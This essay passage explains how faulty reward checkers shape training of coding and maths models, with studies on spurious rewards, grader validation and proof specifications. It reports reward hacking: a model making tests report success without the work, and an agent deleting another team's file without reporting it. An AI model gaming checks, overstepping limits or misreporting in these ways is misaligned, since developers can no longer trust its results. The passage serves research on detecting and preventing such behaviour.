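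Now suppose that one kind of wrong program, which ignores an untested case and makes up 4.9% of the attempts, always passes, while every other wrong program fails. The checker's error rate is still 5%, but this kind earns 1 each time, the same as a right program. The equation gives both kinds the same growth rate, so their ratio stays at 4.9 to 2 while all the other programs disappear. At the end, the developers see a score of 100%, although only 29% of the programs are right, up from 2% at the start.

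Tests usually make this second kind of error. Running the same program on the same tests normally gives the same result, so if the tests miss a bug once, they will miss it every time.

Experiments with random errors agree with the first calculation. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses a similar equation to predict that training succeeds if the checker accepts right programs more often than wrong ones, that is, if (1 − r) − a is above zero. On this account, a poor checker that meets this condition mostly just slows training. In the paper's experiments, which added random errors to the rewards for programming tasks, learning broke down at about the predicted point.

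In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues found that a model could improve at mathematics problems, where the checker compares a final answer with a recorded one, even when its rewards had nothing to do with whether its answers were right. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a standard test rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards, 24.1 points when only a particular wrong answer earned a reward, and 29.1 points with correct rewards. Models from two other families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2, often gained nothing from the spurious rewards.

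Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the gains must have come from something the Qwen model could already do. Shao and colleagues point to its habit of working through problems by writing code, which became more frequent during training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), by Wu and colleagues, offers another explanation, that the model had probably seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of a problem, it could often complete the rest word for word. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards produced steady improvement. The finding that inaccurate rewards can improve a model therefore seems to be limited to one family of models on familiar problems.

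False rejection also slows learning because training treats a correct answer as a failure. *TinyV* (2025) examined a large set of mathematics problems and found that the checker had wrongly rejected over 38% of the models' responses, often because the answer was in an unexpected format. Adding a small language model to catch such cases raised pass rates by up to 10% and made training faster.

The harmful results come from errors that a model can find and repeat. In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI described a training run in which a model learned to make tests report success without doing the work. The same flaw affected many of its coding tasks, so what it learned on one task also worked on the others. A checker that made ten times as many errors, but at random, would probably have done less damage.

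Developers also cannot judge a checker by its error rate alone, because researchers usually measure that rate on programs written before training, when an exploit may be too rare to appear in the sample. Training then makes the exploit common, which changes the mix of programs the checker receives, much as the hospital in the pneumonia example changed the mix of treatments by acting on the predictions.

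### How often agents cheat

Exploiting a faulty reward is usually called reward hacking. It is an extreme form of the problem with proxy labels, because the model actively searches for cases where the proxy and the real aim differ. A coding model may write a program that handles only the inputs it expects the tests to use, or it may interfere with the scoring.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A low rate is evidently achievable, but the tracker does not show what the developers of the models that cheated less did differently.

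These rates cover more than exploiting code tests. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan also counts reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion, which better code tests would not have prevented.

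### Stronger tests and human review

Adding tests is the most direct fix. HumanEval+ showed that it works well for short functions, but it is harder for large projects. A new test may require one particular implementation, so adding tests to reduce false acceptance can increase false rejection. Language models can write tests cheaply, but a model that misses a case when writing a program may also miss it when writing the tests.

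Developers can test the grader as well as the program. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents 100 tasks in which the reference solution must score 1, while the untouched code and a change that does nothing must both score 0. Nearly half of the tasks also come with extra patches that the grader has to classify correctly, some valid alternatives to the reference solution and others lazy or deliberately deceptive. These controls catch graders that reject correct solutions or accept bad ones before any model is evaluated. They can't catch an exploit that nobody thought of, and the tasks without extra patches have only the basic checks.

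FrontierCode used a similar process. Each task's writer tried to get a passing score with a bad solution, then tried to write a good one that the grader would reject. If a valid patch uses different names from those in the tests, a language model adapts the tests to fit it. That could have let correct patches pass in the `get_annotation` task, but the language model might also change the tests so much that a wrong patch passes. Another check runs the graded model's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, because a test that passes both before and after the fix doesn't detect the bug.

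Lu and colleagues say that this work cut errors by 81%. They give the figure once for false acceptances compared with SWE-Bench Pro and once for all misclassifications compared with other leading benchmarks, so it is unclear what the figure measures.

Human review covers requirements that are hard to test, such as whether the next programmer will understand the code, but it is slow and inconsistent. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, and METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their projects had once accepted. A model also writes too many programs during reinforcement learning for people to review them all. Developers can use a language model as the reviewer, but the model in training can then exploit the reviewer's mistakes. People are probably most useful for checking the graders and a sample of the programs that pass, especially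 on hard tasks, where most of the false acceptances occur according to the calculation above.

### Proofs and the conditions they omit

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input to a program, whereas a test checks only one at a time. The developer writes a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do, and a person or a model then proves that the program satisfies it. A proof checker such as Lean verifies each step. If the checker works properly, a program with a verified proof meets the specification on every input, which rules out this kind of false acceptance.

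But the guarantee covers only what the specification contains. If a developer specifies only that a sorting program's output must be in ascending order for every input list, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification, and a checker will rightly accept a proof that it does. The developer also has to state that the output contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Even then, the specification doesn't limit how long the program can take to run.

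This has happened with software that billions of people use. When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, the phone and the network exchange messages to agree on an encryption key. Researchers proved this exchange secure in 2005. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using. This reset a counter the device needed to encrypt each message differently, so the attacker could decrypt some of the traffic. The proof had correctly established that the key stayed secret and that nobody could forge the messages, but it included no condition that a device must install each key only once.

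A mathematical problem that an AI system solved in November 2025 shows the same gap in a pure form. Choose some whole numbers d₁ to dₖ, all at least 3, for which

1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dₖ − 1) ≥ 1

Paul Erdős asked whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of certain chosen numbers, using each power of each number at most once. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/(3−1) + 1/(4−1) + 1/(7−1) = 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, found a proof, and Lean verified it.

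The proof is short because the statement allows the power d⁰, which is always 1. Take any power x on the list. The powers of dᵢ smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(dᵢ − 1), so the smaller powers of all the chosen numbers add up to at least x − 1. Each power is therefore at most 1 more than the sum of all the smaller ones. This is enough to reach every whole number, by a known result called Brown's criterion.

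In a 1996 paper, Erdős and three colleagues asked a harder question that excludes the 1s. It also requires that the chosen numbers have no common factor, because otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that Erdős had posed the problem in three papers but left out a key condition in two of them, and that without that condition the problem follows from the known criterion. Aristotle's proof is correct, but its theorem does not answer the 1996 question.

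Specifications are often much shorter than the programs they describe, so a person can check them more easily than the code. Developers can also test whether a specification accepts deliberately bad programs, as Pigott does with graders. The program that returns an empty list would quickly expose the faulty definition of sorting. This method would have found the gap in the Wi-Fi proof only if someone had thought of a device that installs the same key twice.
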